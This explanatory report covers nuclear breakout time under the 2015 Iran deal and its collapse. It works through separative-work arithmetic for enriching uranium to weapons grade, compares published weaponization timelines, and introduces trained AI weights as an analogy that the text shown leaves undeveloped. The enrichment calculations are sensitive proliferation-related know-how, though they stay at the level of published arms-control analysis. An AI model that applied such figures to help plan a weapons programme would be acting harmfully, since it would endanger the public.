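# Nuclear breakout time and weaponization as an analogy for trained AI weights

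## Background: enriched uranium, the Iran deal and trained AI models

Breakout time is the time a state would need, once it decided to do so, to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear bomb. Diplomats used the measure to negotiate the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, setting limits meant to keep Iran's breakout time at about a year. Some researchers who work on international agreements about artificial intelligence now want a similar measure of the time a country would need to get from a permitted state, such as training only models below an agreed size, to a prohibited capability. Whether this would show the parties to an AI agreement how much warning they would have if one of them broke it depends largely on what a trained AI model is and which part of a bomb programme it resembles.

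### Enriched uranium

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ in weight. More than 99 percent of it is uranium-238. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the other 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which can sustain a fission chain reaction. In a chain reaction, each splitting atom causes others to split, releasing large amounts of energy. Most power reactors need a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium contains, and a bomb needs a far higher one. Enrichment raises that share.

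Enrichment plants separate uranium isotopes by their small difference in weight, because the isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it at high speed in centrifuges, where the lighter uranium-235 separates from the heavier uranium-238. A single centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so the gas passes through many of them in stages and, as Newsday describes it, grows richer bit by bit. Engineers call a set of centrifuges piped together this way a cascade.

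Four enrichment levels come up often in discussions of Iran. The middle column below, calculated from the percentages alone, gives the weight of uranium-238 that remains for each kilogram of uranium-235.

| Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-238 per kg of uranium-235 | What the level means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7% | about 142 kg | Natural uranium |
| 3.67% | about 26 kg | Power-reactor fuel; the ceiling in the 2015 deal |
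| 20% | 4 kg | Fuel for some research reactors; the start of "highly enriched" uranium |
| 60% | about 0.7 kg | The highest level Iran has stockpiled |
| 90% | about 0.1 kg | Weapons-grade |

The column shows why the last steps are short. Enriching natural uranium to 3.67 percent removes more than four-fifths of the unwanted uranium-238, although the product is still only reactor fuel. At 60 percent, less than a kilogram remains to be removed. The Independent likewise explains that going from 60 to 90 percent is easier than reaching 60 because less uranium-238 is left to remove. The kilograms rank the steps correctly but are only a rough guide to the effort, which specialists measure in separative work units (SWU). A stockpile of enriched uranium is, in effect, stored enrichment work.

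The labels are also less precise than they seem. According to The Independent, a state could in principle build a weapon from uranium enriched to 20 percent, but it would be larger and heavier than one made from 90 percent material. The same centrifuges can make both reactor fuel and bomb material, so an inspector who finds a working cascade learns little about what its owner intends.

### The material and the device

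A nuclear bomb needs enough weapons-grade material and a device that can make it explode. The material can be plutonium, which reactors produce, or highly enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear programmes, treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for one bomb and calls this amount a significant quantity.

Building the device is a separate engineering problem. *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the implosion type that Iran once worked on. A shell of high explosive surrounds the nuclear material and, when it detonates, squeezes the material rapidly and evenly until a chain reaction can sustain itself. The builders have to turn the uranium gas into metal, cast and machine the metal into a core, and make explosives and detonators that fire with the right timing.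 They also need a working design and, for a usable weapon, a way to fit the device to a missile. Together, these steps are called weaponization.

A state can be far along in either enrichment or weaponization without being far along in the other. According to US assessments, Iran halted its weapons programme, which had aimed to build a warhead for the Shahab-3 missile, in late 2003, but it kept enriching uranium for years. IAEA reports have indicated that Iran still lacks a viable weapon design and a suitable detonation system.

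### The 2015 deal and its collapse

Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States in Vienna on 14 July 2015. The European Union's foreign policy chief also took part. In the preface, reproduced in The Iran Primer's *The Final Deal* (2015), Iran reaffirmed that it would never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". In return, the other parties agreed to lift nuclear-related sanctions.

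Inspectors cannot check a pledge of that kind by counting anything, but the deal also set numerical limits. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that strongly supported the agreement, lists them in *Understanding the JCPOA*. In July 2015 Iran had more than 19,000 centrifuges installed, of which about 10,200 were enriching uranium. Under the deal it could enrich with only 5,060 for ten years, all of them the old and crash-prone IR-1 model and all at one site, Natanz. For fifteen years it could not enrich above 3.67 percent or hold more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. The 300 kg refers to uranium hexafluoride gas or the equivalent in other chemical forms, so Iran could not appear to shrink its stockpile by turning gas into powder. The deal also limited newer centrifuges, which mattered because experts thought one of them, the IR-2M, was three to five times as efficient as the IR-1.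 Iran also agreed to remove the core of its unfinished Arak reactor, which would close its plutonium route to a bomb.

As a member of the 1968 Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, Iran has a comprehensive safeguards agreement that requires it to declare its entire inventory of certain nuclear materials. IAEA inspectors compare measured amounts with declared ones to detect missing material, a practice called material accountancy. The JCPOA added real-time monitoring of enrichment levels, seals that alert the agency if anyone tampers with a stored centrifuge, and surveillance of centrifuge production for 20 years and of uranium mines and mills for 25. If the IAEA wanted to visit a suspicious site and Iran objected, a joint commission could secure access within 24 days.

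The IAEA monitored Iran's mines and workshops as well as its enrichment plants, which were under constant observation. The Arms Control Association judged that if Iran did cheat, it would more likely do so by sneak-out, meaning production at secret sites, than by a dash at the declared ones. A secret programme would have needed its own ore, gas and centrifuges. Monitoring each link of the supply chain made it harder for Iran to feed a hidden plant from a declared source.

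The Iran deal took effect on 16 January 2016. By then, the IAEA had certified that Iran had eliminated 98 percent of its uranium stockpile and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group.

The JCPOA held for a little over two years, until President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was ending its participation. Iran kept to the limits at first, but from July 2019 the IAEA verified that some Iranian activities exceeded them. In February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring that the deal required, leaving inspectors with only the older safeguards agreement. It later enriched uranium to 60 percent. The Congressional Research Service reports that by mid-2025 Iran was over the deal's limits on installed centrifuges, the size and enrichment of its stockpile, and the number of enrichment sites.

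Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined in. Over twelve days the two countries destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy 2026, *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*). Both governments argued that Iran was getting too close to being able to make a weapon, while the IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. The disagreement is partly about whether to judge the threat by Iran's large stock of near-weapons-grade uranium or by evidence of work on a bomb.

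The deal legally ended that autumn, though the parties disagree about how. France, Germany and the United Kingdom cited Iran's violations and triggered "snapback". The Security Council resolution endorsing the deal included this procedure, which no member could block. The earlier UN sanctions returned on 28 September 2025, along with a ban on Iranian enrichment, as Davenport (2025) reported in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Iran called the move illegal and maintained that the resolution expired on 18 October 2025. The *Press Statement on the Expiration of United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231* (2025), published by Iran Watch, contains Iran's declaration that all restrictions on its programme ended with the resolution. The Congressional Research Service wrote in its October 2026 update that the JCPOA "effectively is no longer in force".

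On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and a number of senior officials and starting a war that has not formally ended. The nearest thing to a successor agreement is a 14-point memorandum from June 2026. According to i24NEWS's *Full text of US-Iran MoU read aloud by senior administration official* (2026), Iran reaffirmed that it would not procure or develop nuclear weapons. The two governments agreed to deal with its enriched stockpile through a mechanism still to be negotiated, with dilution inside Iran under IAEA supervision as the baseline method, and left enrichment itself to a final deal due within 60 days. In the meantime Iran was to keep its programme as it stood. The paragraph on the stockpile and enrichment sets no limit on either, so the memorandum has no equivalent of the JCPOA's limits of 5,060 centrifuges, 3.67 percent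 enrichment and 300 kg of enriched uranium. Davenport (2026), in *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step*, noted at the time that US officials had said little about what monitoring they would demand.

No final deal has been reached. Vice President Vance told Reuters in October that Iran would have to make a "meaningful" cut to its enrichment capacity, and *Vance leads behind-the-scenes push for new Iran deal* (Ravid, 2026) reported that by early November he was working privately towards a new agreement. Later that month, *Iran live updates* (ABC News, 2026) described the talks as stalled, with both sides still exchanging strikes. Iran has refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites until the war ends permanently, according to *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* (Stephen). At the IAEA's November board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling",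 and *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) noted that its highly enriched uranium remains unaccounted for. On 4 December, *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* (CBS News) reported that Iran's top security official had called the country's conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz non-negotiable, while Trump argued that the United States did not need a deal.

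### Trained AI models

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large mathematical function containing adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and the model's output is gibberish. During a training run, computers feed the model enormous amounts of text, have it predict each next fragment, measure the error, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. They repeat this an immense number of times. The developers don't choose the individual weights, but they save them to a file when the run stops. The model consists of that file and a fairly short program for running it.

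After this first stage, a model mostly continues whatever text it receives. Developers then give it further, usually cheaper rounds of training, called post-training, that teach it to follow instructions or work through problems, often with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Using the finished model to get answers is called inference.

These activities need very different amounts of compute, a term for both the chips and the calculation they perform. Training a leading model occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, which requires large data centres and a great deal of electricity. Copying the trained model takes almost no compute. A model with 400 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, is an 800-gigabyte file. It fits on a portable drive, and a connection of ten gigabits per second transfers it in about eleven minutes. The copy is exact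 and the original stays where it was. Whoever holds the copy does not have to repeat any of the training, but does need some chips for inference. One running copy of a model this size would fit in the memory of one or two AI servers.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls and sells access through an app or a programming interface, so customers can use the model without holding the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, and people can then run the model on their own machines or post-train it for their own purposes. The developer cannot recall those copies. "Open-weight" refers only to the weights, and many developers who publish them do not release their training data.

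Trained weights might be like a stockpile of enriched uranium, the stored product of a long and expensive industrial process, or like a nuclear weapon design, which is information that anyone who obtains it can copy and use.

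## What breakout time measured, and how one year was calculated

For the officials who negotiated limits on Iran's enrichment, breakout time was the time Iran would need to produce one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium after deciding to do so. According to *Uranium*, a chapter of the Belfer Center's guide to the deal, the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235 corresponds to about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent, or about 40 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas. Breakout time doesn't include the time needed to turn the gas into metal and build a device, as the Arms Control Association stresses in *Understanding Breakout Calculations*.

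The measure also covers only plants Iran had declared to inspectors. The Congressional Research Service points out that the one-year estimate therefore did not account for a sneak-out.

### A yardstick for negotiators

The JCPOA commits Iran to limits on the number of its centrifuges and the weight of its uranium stockpile, but it sets no breakout time. In *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, Brewer, a former US intelligence official, describes one year as a US objective that negotiators met through those limits. He adds that the figure mattered far less in Tehran than in Washington, where it was one of the main selling points of the deal.

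The Congressional Research Service calls the breakout timeline an unclassified "proxy measure" of Iran's nuclear weapons capabilities. In 2021 a State Department official told the service that breakout was a "useful metric" for quantifying US negotiating goals.

Breakout time let negotiators compare different limits. A centrifuge and a kilogram of enriched gas both shorten the time to a bomb, so they could trade one against the other and check the result. In March 2015 a US official told reporters that the team tested every combination of options against its "fundamental redline" on breakout, and that a concession in one place had to be offset in another. According to the same briefing, in Iran Watch's *Senior Administration Officials Discuss Iran Nuclear Talks (Excerpts)* (2015), seven US national laboratories worked on the technical questions. Each of the six governments facing Iran ran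 its own model. As far as the official knew, none had shown its method to the others, but their results were "remarkably similar".

### The separative work calculation

The US method is classified. In *Evaluating Key Components of a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, Albright (2015) told the Senate that officials had described it to his institute as similar in approach to the institute's own. But the physics is public, and a simple version of the calculation comes close to the official estimate.

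An enrichment plant takes in uranium, called feed, and splits it into a small amount of richer product and a large amount of poorer waste, called tails. The weights have to balance, both for the uranium as a whole and for the uranium-235 in it. To put a number on the effort, engineers use a value function, in which x is the share of uranium-235 written as a fraction:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

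The function is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises towards either pure one. Separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what goes in. With P, T and F for the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and p, t and f for their shares of uranium-235:

Work in SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

Suppose Iran starts from natural uranium, at 0.711 percent, and leaves 0.3 percent in the tails. Each kilogram of 90 percent product then takes (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kg, of feed. One significant quantity is 27.8 kg of product, so Iran would feed in about 6,062 kg of uranium and discard about 6,035 kg. The value function comes to 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed:

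27.8 × 1.758 + 6,035 × 5.771 − 6,062 × 4.869 ≈ 5,360 SWU

Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, used a round 5,000 SWU in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. That figure fits a plant that leaves slightly more uranium-235 in its tails, which takes less separative work but more ore.

Iran would have started with partly enriched uranium, however, because the deal let it keep 300 kg of gas enriched to 3.67 percent. Uranium makes up 67.6 percent of the gas by weight, so this stock held 202.8 kg of uranium. By the same formula, each of those kilograms had taken about 4.66 SWU to enrich. The whole stock had taken about 944 SWU, leaving about 4,416 still to do.

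The remaining input is the enrichment rate of each machine. Heinonen reported that Iran's IR-1 centrifuges had averaged between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year each. Albright put the capacity of the Fordow plant at about 2,500 SWU a year, which works out to about 0.9 SWU for each of the 2,710 IR-1s that the IAEA had counted there. At that rate, the 5,060 permitted machines supply about 4,554 SWU a year. Dividing 4,416 by 4,554 gives 0.97 of a year, or 11.6 months.

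That agreement with the official figure is partly luck, since the answer is 10.5 months at 1 SWU per machine and 14 at 0.75. The calculation also treats the plant as ready to make weapons-grade uranium from the first day and ignores any extra machines Iran might install. Strategic Simplicity's *Coming Up Short*, a newsletter article with a deliberately crude model, accounts for both. It starts with 5,000 SWU of annual capacity and 300 kg of 3.67 percent material, and has Iran add two groups of about 170 centrifuges every month. After seven months Iran has the 1,000 kg of low-enriched material the model requires for one bomb, and it needs almost two more months to enrich this to 90 percent. Re-piping the plant pushes the total from about nine months towards a year. Albright's institute, using about 6,000 IR-1s and the same 300 kg, estimated an average of 12 to 14 months and a minimum of 11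 to 12.

### What the stockpile was worth

The same formula gives the amount of enrichment work that has already been done on a stockpile. The table shows the results for producing one significant quantity from four starting points, again with 0.3 percent tails.

| Starting material | Uranium needed for one bomb | Share of the work already done | Work left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural, 0.711% | about 6,060 kg | none | about 5,360 SWU |
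| 3.67% | about 740 kg | 64% | about 1,920 SWU |
| 20% | about 126 kg | 90% | about 510 SWU |
| 60% | about 42 kg | 98% | about 130 SWU |

These shares match those cited during the debate over the deal. Nephew, a former US negotiator writing for Brookings (2015), wrote that enriching natural uranium to about 4 percent takes 60 to 70 percent of the work. Davenport, in the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), wrote that reaching 20 percent takes about 90 percent of it.

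The table also shows why Iran's breakout time was so short before the deal. Iran had several tonnes of low-enriched gas, and one bomb takes only about 1,100 kg of it, so the first 64 percent of the enrichment work was already done. The roughly 10,200 centrifuges then enriching uranium could have done the remaining 1,920 SWU in about two and a half months.

Neither of the deal's main limits would have produced a one-year breakout time by itself. The calculation gives about five months if Iran had cut its centrifuges to 5,060 but kept its gas, and just under six if it had given up all but 300 kg of the gas but kept 10,200 machines running. By the same formula, the 300 kg that Iran kept saved as much enrichment work as 1,050 IR-1s do in a year, so a deal with no stockpile could have allowed about that many more centrifuges at the same breakout time.

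Iran had reached 60 percent enrichment by 2021, and very little work is left at that level. A state in a hurry can reduce the work further by leaving more uranium-235 in the tails. If Iran had enriched its 60 percent material and discarded tails that were still 20 percent uranium-235, it would have used about 49 kg of uranium per bomb instead of 42, but needed only about 62 SWU. That is little more than 1 percent of the work needed when starting from natural uranium. The 5,060 old centrifuges that the JCPOA allowed could do it in about five days. In the newsletter model, Iran's newer machines each deliver about 6 SWU a year, so a single group of 170 would need about three weeks.

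### Disputes over the inputs

Critics attacked the one-year figure during the talks, and most of their objections concerned what Iran would have available when it broke out.

Heinonen calculated a breakout time of nine months for 6,500 IR-1 centrifuges running on natural uranium, and seven to eight if Iran also kept 500 kg of low-enriched gas. He asked what assumptions Washington was using to reach one year. Much of the gap came from the deal's terms, which he had taken from press reports before there was a final text. With the 5,060 machines in the actual deal, his figures give almost 12 months from natural uranium and a little under ten with the permitted stock included, which is still short of the official estimate. The remaining dispute is about the output of the IR-1, which had performed well below its theoretical capacity. Heinonen assumed its best recent rate, while the Belfer Center's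 guide says that the one-year estimate was based on the performance that inspectors had observed. Nephew thought 1 SWU a year per machine was a reasonable average but still defended the one-year estimate, because he also counted the time Iran would lose installing and balancing machines.

The stored centrifuges were a larger worry. Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, wrote in The New York Times that it was "laughable" to suppose Iran would run only its 5,060 permitted machines and leave some 14,000 spares in storage. Nephew, in Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, agreed that Iran would use the spares but doubted that it could install them quickly. Iran had installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and 6,000 in the following year. Centrifuges also tend to break when technicians rush the work, and inspectors would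 notice the installation.

Albright worried less about the old machines than about roughly 1,000 of the stronger IR-2m model, which he thought Iran could reinstall within several months. Heinonen rated the IR-2m at 5 SWU a year, so 1,000 of them would more than double the permitted capacity. By the formula, if Iran had them running after six months, it would reach one significant quantity in just under nine months instead of 11.6.

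Small amounts of more highly enriched material would have had a similar effect. In mid-2015 Iran held about 228 kg of uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent, much of it as powder, scrap or waste from making reactor fuel. US officials excluded any uranium that Iran had mixed with aluminium for fuel from their estimates, because they judged that recovering it would take too long. Albright disagreed, citing Iraq, which in 1990 needed only four months to install equipment for recovering highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel. He calculated that recovering 34 kg within the first six months would cut the average breakout time to 10 or 11 months. This is plausible under the formula, since 34 kg at 20 percent represents about 1,300 SWU of enrichment work, more than the whole permitted stock of low-enriched gas does.

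Iran could also have let the permitted stock grow. Its centrifuges would produce about 100 kg of low-enriched gas a month, all of which it had to dilute or ship out to stay under 300 kg. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) warned in an early 2015 article that Iran could fake a breakdown or a shipping delay and be well over the cap by the time other governments recognised a breakout. FPRI preferred a much lower limit on centrifuges, because Iran could not pass off installing new machines as an industrial accident. Albright thought that a few hundred extra kilograms would cut breakout time to about 12 months or slightly under, and that more than 1,000 kg, combined with some uranium enriched to 20 percent, could cut it to less than six months.

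Other uncertainties would have slowed Iran down. The Belfer Center's guide notes that Iran's cascades were not arranged for making highly enriched uranium and that Iran had never practised making it, so its leaders could not have been confident about their own timetable.

How much uranium a bomb needs is also disputed. Kuperman and others said a competent designer could use less than 25 kg. If 20 kg were enough, the calculated breakout time would be just under nine months. Nephew replied that a state risking war for its first bomb would want to be sure it worked. Davenport thought Iran might need more than the IAEA's 25 kg, to allow for waste in manufacturing.

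The opposite objection is that no government would break out for a single bomb. Davenport argued that one untested device would have little value as a deterrent and would invite an attack. FPRI, from a more hawkish position, agreed. It argued that Iran would have to use up one device in a test, and that even three bombs' worth might not be enough, since North Korea's first two tests had failed. On the same assumptions as before, producing two significant quantities under the deal's limits would have taken about 26 months. The one-bomb standard therefore made Iran look closer to a usable arsenal than it was, but it was still useful for setting limits because it marked the earliest point at which Iran could have enough material for a bomb.

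### Why one year

In *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?*, Chin and Lincy (2015) cite a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore as the earliest prominent mention of the one-year benchmark they could find. Samore, who had recently left his post as President Obama's coordinator on weapons of mass destruction, said that a year's notice would be "more than enough time to destroy the facility". By October, Secretary of State John Kerry was calling a minimum of a year a "very clear standard" that would give the United States an opportunity to respond. In early 2015 the British foreign secretary described it as the six powers' "key red line". The reasoning, according to Chin and Lincy, was that within a year governments could detect the violation, impose sanctions and, if those failed, use force.

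The one-year figure was partly a choice. Robert Einhorn, a former senior State Department official, proposed centrifuge limits that would give a breakout time of at least six to twelve months in Brookings' *A Former U.S. Negotiator Maps the Iran End Game*. In May 2014 he said that the length would "come down to a political judgment". Some people wanted six months or less and others as much as two years, according to Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014). When a reporter asked a senior US official in March 2015 why the government had picked a year rather than nine or fifteen months, the official first replied that the decision was so old that "I actually would have to go back". PJ Media's *What's the Diplomatic Breakout Time for Stopping an Iranian Bomb?* (2015), a hostile opinion column, emphasized that answer. The official went on to describe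 classified calculations, but calculations can show only how long a given set of limits would hold Iran back, not whether that is long enough.

Heinonen treated breakout time as the sum of detection time and action time, which is the time left to respond after inspectors detect the violation and before Iran has enough material for a weapon. If Iran broke out openly, he expected the IAEA to notice within two weeks at worst, and its board to need another week or two to act. If Iran tried to hide the breakout, inspectors would depend on environmental samples, which take at least two months to analyse, and on a second set that takes at least another month. He thought this would leave three or four months to act if the breakout time were seven or eight months. With a twelve-month breakout time, the same delays would leave eight or nine months.

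Whether eight or nine months is enough depends on how governments plan to respond. Sanctions probably need longer. Chin and Lincy quote the Princeton physicist Robert Goldston, who called it "illusory" to expect new sanctions to change a decision to build a bomb within a year, and they concluded that the one-year standard relied on the threat of force. Air strikes need far less than a year. International Crisis Group argued during the talks that the United States could launch strikes within days, so there was "little practical difference" between six, 12 and 24 months. FPRI allowed a few weeks for bombing the plants. It also cited Samore's explanation for the one-year standard, which was that the administration needed a nominal year to sell the deal to Congress and US allies.

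Heinonen's figures of weeks and months set a minimum for the benchmark, since any workable breakout time has to be longer than detection and confirmation take. A breakout time above that minimum left more room for diplomacy and made a dash less tempting, but the technical record gives no particular reason to choose twelve months. Brewer wrote in 2021 that there was "nothing magical" about one year and that, with the deal's monitoring in place, the United States could detect and respond to a breakout within months. Einhorn said in 2022 that six months would be enough.

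### From a year to a week

In April 2015, Kerry gave the official estimate of Iran's breakout time as two to three months and said the deal would extend it to a year (*Secretary Kerry's Remarks on Nuclear Talks in Lausanne, Switzerland*). US officials repeated the one-year figure for as long as Iran kept to the limits, after which the estimates fell quickly. The National reported that Colin Kahl, the third-ranking official in the Defense Department, told a House hearing in 2023 that the time had shrunk from about 12 months in 2018 to "about 12 days".

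| Period | Estimated breakout time | Where the estimate appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013, before the interim deal | 2–3 months | Arms Control Association |
| 2016 to early 2019, under the JCPOA | about 12 months | Arms Control Association |
| June 2020 | 3–6 months | Arms Control Association |
| March 2022 | as little as one week | Congressional Research Service |
| 2023 | about 12 days | The National |
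| May 2025 | "probably less than one week" | Congressional Research Service |

The estimates fell mainly as the stockpile grew. By June 2020 Iran had 1,088 kg of uranium enriched to between 2 and 4.5 percent, more than enough for one bomb if enriched further, and was running about 1,000 more IR-1s than the deal allowed, along with several hundred advanced machines. In April 2021 it began making 60 percent material. After that, so little enrichment work remained that the estimates depended on details such as how fast technicians could rearrange the cascades. That may be why the 2023 figure is longer than the 2022 figure, although Iran had kept enriching in between. One official was giving a minimum and the other a rough central figure.

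Davenport noted that breakout time had fallen sharply over the year to mid-2020 with no sign that Iran had decided to build a weapon. Iran announced each breach to inspectors in advance and said it would reverse the breaches if sanctions relief resumed. The Crisis Group had made a similar observation before the deal, when Iran spent about four years with a breakout time under six months without moving to build a weapon. Breakout time measures capacity, and Davenport complained that politicians kept reading it as a measure of intent. She warned that treating the end of the breakout period as the last moment to intervene could also serve as an argument for a military strike.

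Since the attacks of June 2025 the calculation has had no reliable inputs. The IAEA believes that Iran's stockpile is still in the country and estimates that it includes 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 percent, enough for at least six bombs by the arithmetic above. US and Iranian officials have said in 2026 that Iran has not resumed enrichment. How quickly it could do so depends on whether it can dig out the stockpile and how many working centrifuges it has, and nobody outside Iran can currently determine either.

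### Why the year would not have lasted

The JCPOA was never meant to hold Iran's breakout time at one year indefinitely. In February 2015 a US official promised a one-year breakout time only "for a double-digit number of years" (*Background Briefing*, 2015). From year 11, Iran could start replacing its IR-1 centrifuges with better ones.

Iran's detailed plan for those years was not public, and estimates of the decline varied. Albright reported that, according to one negotiator, the aim was a breakout time of six months in year 13. After the Associated Press revealed in July 2016 that Iran planned to install several thousand newer centrifuges from year 11, his institute put the figure at four months from year 13, according to INSS's *One Year to Implementation of the JCPOA* (2017). That estimate is plausible under the formula, because with the stockpile still capped, a four-month breakout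 requires about 13,250 SWU a year, which roughly 2,650 IR-2m machines would supply at 5 SWU each. For year 15, some contributors to the Belfer Center's guide expected a return to two or three months, and others a few weeks.

The deal had already collapsed by January 2026, when its enrichment limits were due to start expiring. In February 2022, during attempts to revive it, US officials told The Wall Street Journal that even a fully restored JCPOA would leave Iran less than a year from a bomb's worth of uranium, as Iran International's *US Officials* reported. Iran would have been closer to a bomb's worth under the same limits because of what it had learned by breaking them.

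Brewer explains that before 2015 Iran had so little experience with advanced centrifuges that analysts expected it to rely on the IR-1 in a breakout, even though it had installed about 1,000 IR-2ms. It has since run the IR-2m and later models in large numbers, so it could trust them. Iran can dilute its uranium and store its centrifuges under inspection, but its engineers would keep what they have learned. A breakout starting with the same 5,060 old machines and 300 kg of gas would now be faster, because Iran would add better machines and do so sooner. Einhorn told the Journal that nothing in a restored deal could compensate for this.

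Strategic Simplicity illustrates the size of the loss with a model that keeps the JCPOA's starting limits but lets Iran install six groups of advanced centrifuges a month, the pace the IAEA observed in 2025. Breakout time falls to four or five months. Even if Iran started with no centrifuges and no enriched uranium, it would be only six or seven months. The author concedes that the model assumes Iran has the machines in storage or can build them quickly, although Israel and the United States have damaged its factories and the IAEA lost most of its ability to monitor them in 2021. Because even a limit of zero centrifuges would leave breakout time under a year, the author argues that a new deal would also need other measures, such as destroying stored machines and restoring inspectors' access to the workshops that make them.

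## Why weaponization was left out of the clock

US officials who said the deal kept Iran a year away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb did not count the time weaponization would take. Their reasons were mostly sound in 2015, but became much weaker once Iran could enrich enough uranium in a week.

### The remaining steps and how long they take

According to Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015), making the metal core, building the explosive assembly and fitting the weapon to a missile all come after enrichment. The Arms Control Association's *Background and Status of Iran's Nuclear Program* adds nuclear test explosions, which states have typically used to perfect their designs, and missile flights with an inert warhead.

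Engineers need the weapons-grade uranium only to make the final core and assemble the bomb. They can run computer models, develop the explosives, practise the metalwork on a stand-in material and fly missiles with dummy warheads years earlier. If a state does as much as it can in parallel, the total time is roughly that of enrichment or the preparatory work, whichever takes longer, plus a short period to make the core and assemble the bomb. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Detecting and Blocking Iran's Nuclear Breakout* concluded on this basis that Iran could have eight warheads in half a year if it made the other components alongside the uranium or had already stocked them.

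Estimates of the time needed for weaponization range from weeks to two years. FDD (2025) gives one of the shorter estimates, drawing on work by Albright and Heinonen. It was published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. The shortest estimate appeared in a January 2025 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Albright's organisation, the Institute for Science and International Security, quoted that article in a published response.

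| Estimate | Whose | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 1 year | US intelligence, 2015; repeated in 2022 | Every step except making the material, done alongside enrichment |
| 6–18 months | Crisis Group, 2015 | The steps after Iran has the material, up to a missile warhead |
| About 2 years | Israeli assessment, 2020 | A bomb, counted from the decision; the material alone would take 6 months |
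| "Several months" | General Mark Milley, 2023 | An actual weapon, with no stated assumptions |
| About 6 months | FDD, 2025 | A crude device, with only days needed for enrichment |
| 3–5 weeks | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025 | A bomb once the material exists, judged from China's experience |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different work. US intelligence assumed that Iran would enrich and weaponize at the same time, so the Congressional Research Service puts the total under the deal at about one year, not two. A State Department official told the service in 2022 that the estimate assumed Iran would fill the gaps in its knowledge in the fastest reasonable way, so it is closer to a minimum than a forecast. The Crisis Group's range is wide because nobody outside Iran knew how far its engineers had got before 2003. The Israeli figure comes from leaks about a briefing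 for the defence minister, according to the Arms Control Association. FDD also gives two years, but for serial production of missile-ready weapons, and the Israeli analysts may have meant something similar. Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave his estimate to Congress without explaining it.

Outsiders can't settle these differences the way they can settle a dispute about enrichment, where anyone with the IAEA's centrifuge counts can redo the separative work calculation. A weaponization estimate depends mainly on what Iranian engineers know how to do, which inspectors can't measure.

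### The argument for counting only the material

No state can build a nuclear weapon without fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Making the material is slow and requires plants that inspectors can watch. The other steps, called weaponization, need only small sites, few people and equipment with ordinary industrial uses, so a state could finish most of them unseen before it began to enrich. Other governments therefore cannot count on weaponization to cause any delay, and can plan only around the time enrichment takes.

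US officials and their advisers made parts of this argument. Writing in *Inflection Point* before the deal, Colin Kahl wanted the United States to remain able to use force to stop Iran from acquiring enough fissile material for a weapon. He did not propose waiting until it had a device. Ernest Moniz, the energy secretary who helped negotiate the deal, told senators that it would give "sufficient lead time to respond", which he measured up to the point when Iran would have enough material for a first bomb.

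Suppose Iran did the preparatory work in secret and it took a year, as US intelligence estimated. In 2013, when breakout time was two to three months, Iran could have worked unseen for nine or ten months before it started enriching, and finished both at about the same time. It would have had a bomb roughly a year after the decision, and inspectors would have seen only the last two or three months of work. Under the JCPOA, Iran would still have needed about a year, but it would have had to start enriching immediately, where inspectors could see it. On the US estimates, the deal gave other governments a year's notice instead of a few months', but did little to postpone the earliest date of an Iranian bomb.

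An implosion bomb needs detonators as well as fissile material, but a workshop can make detonators, and similar equipment has civilian uses, such as in oil exploration. Iran had no civilian use for uranium enriched to 90 percent.

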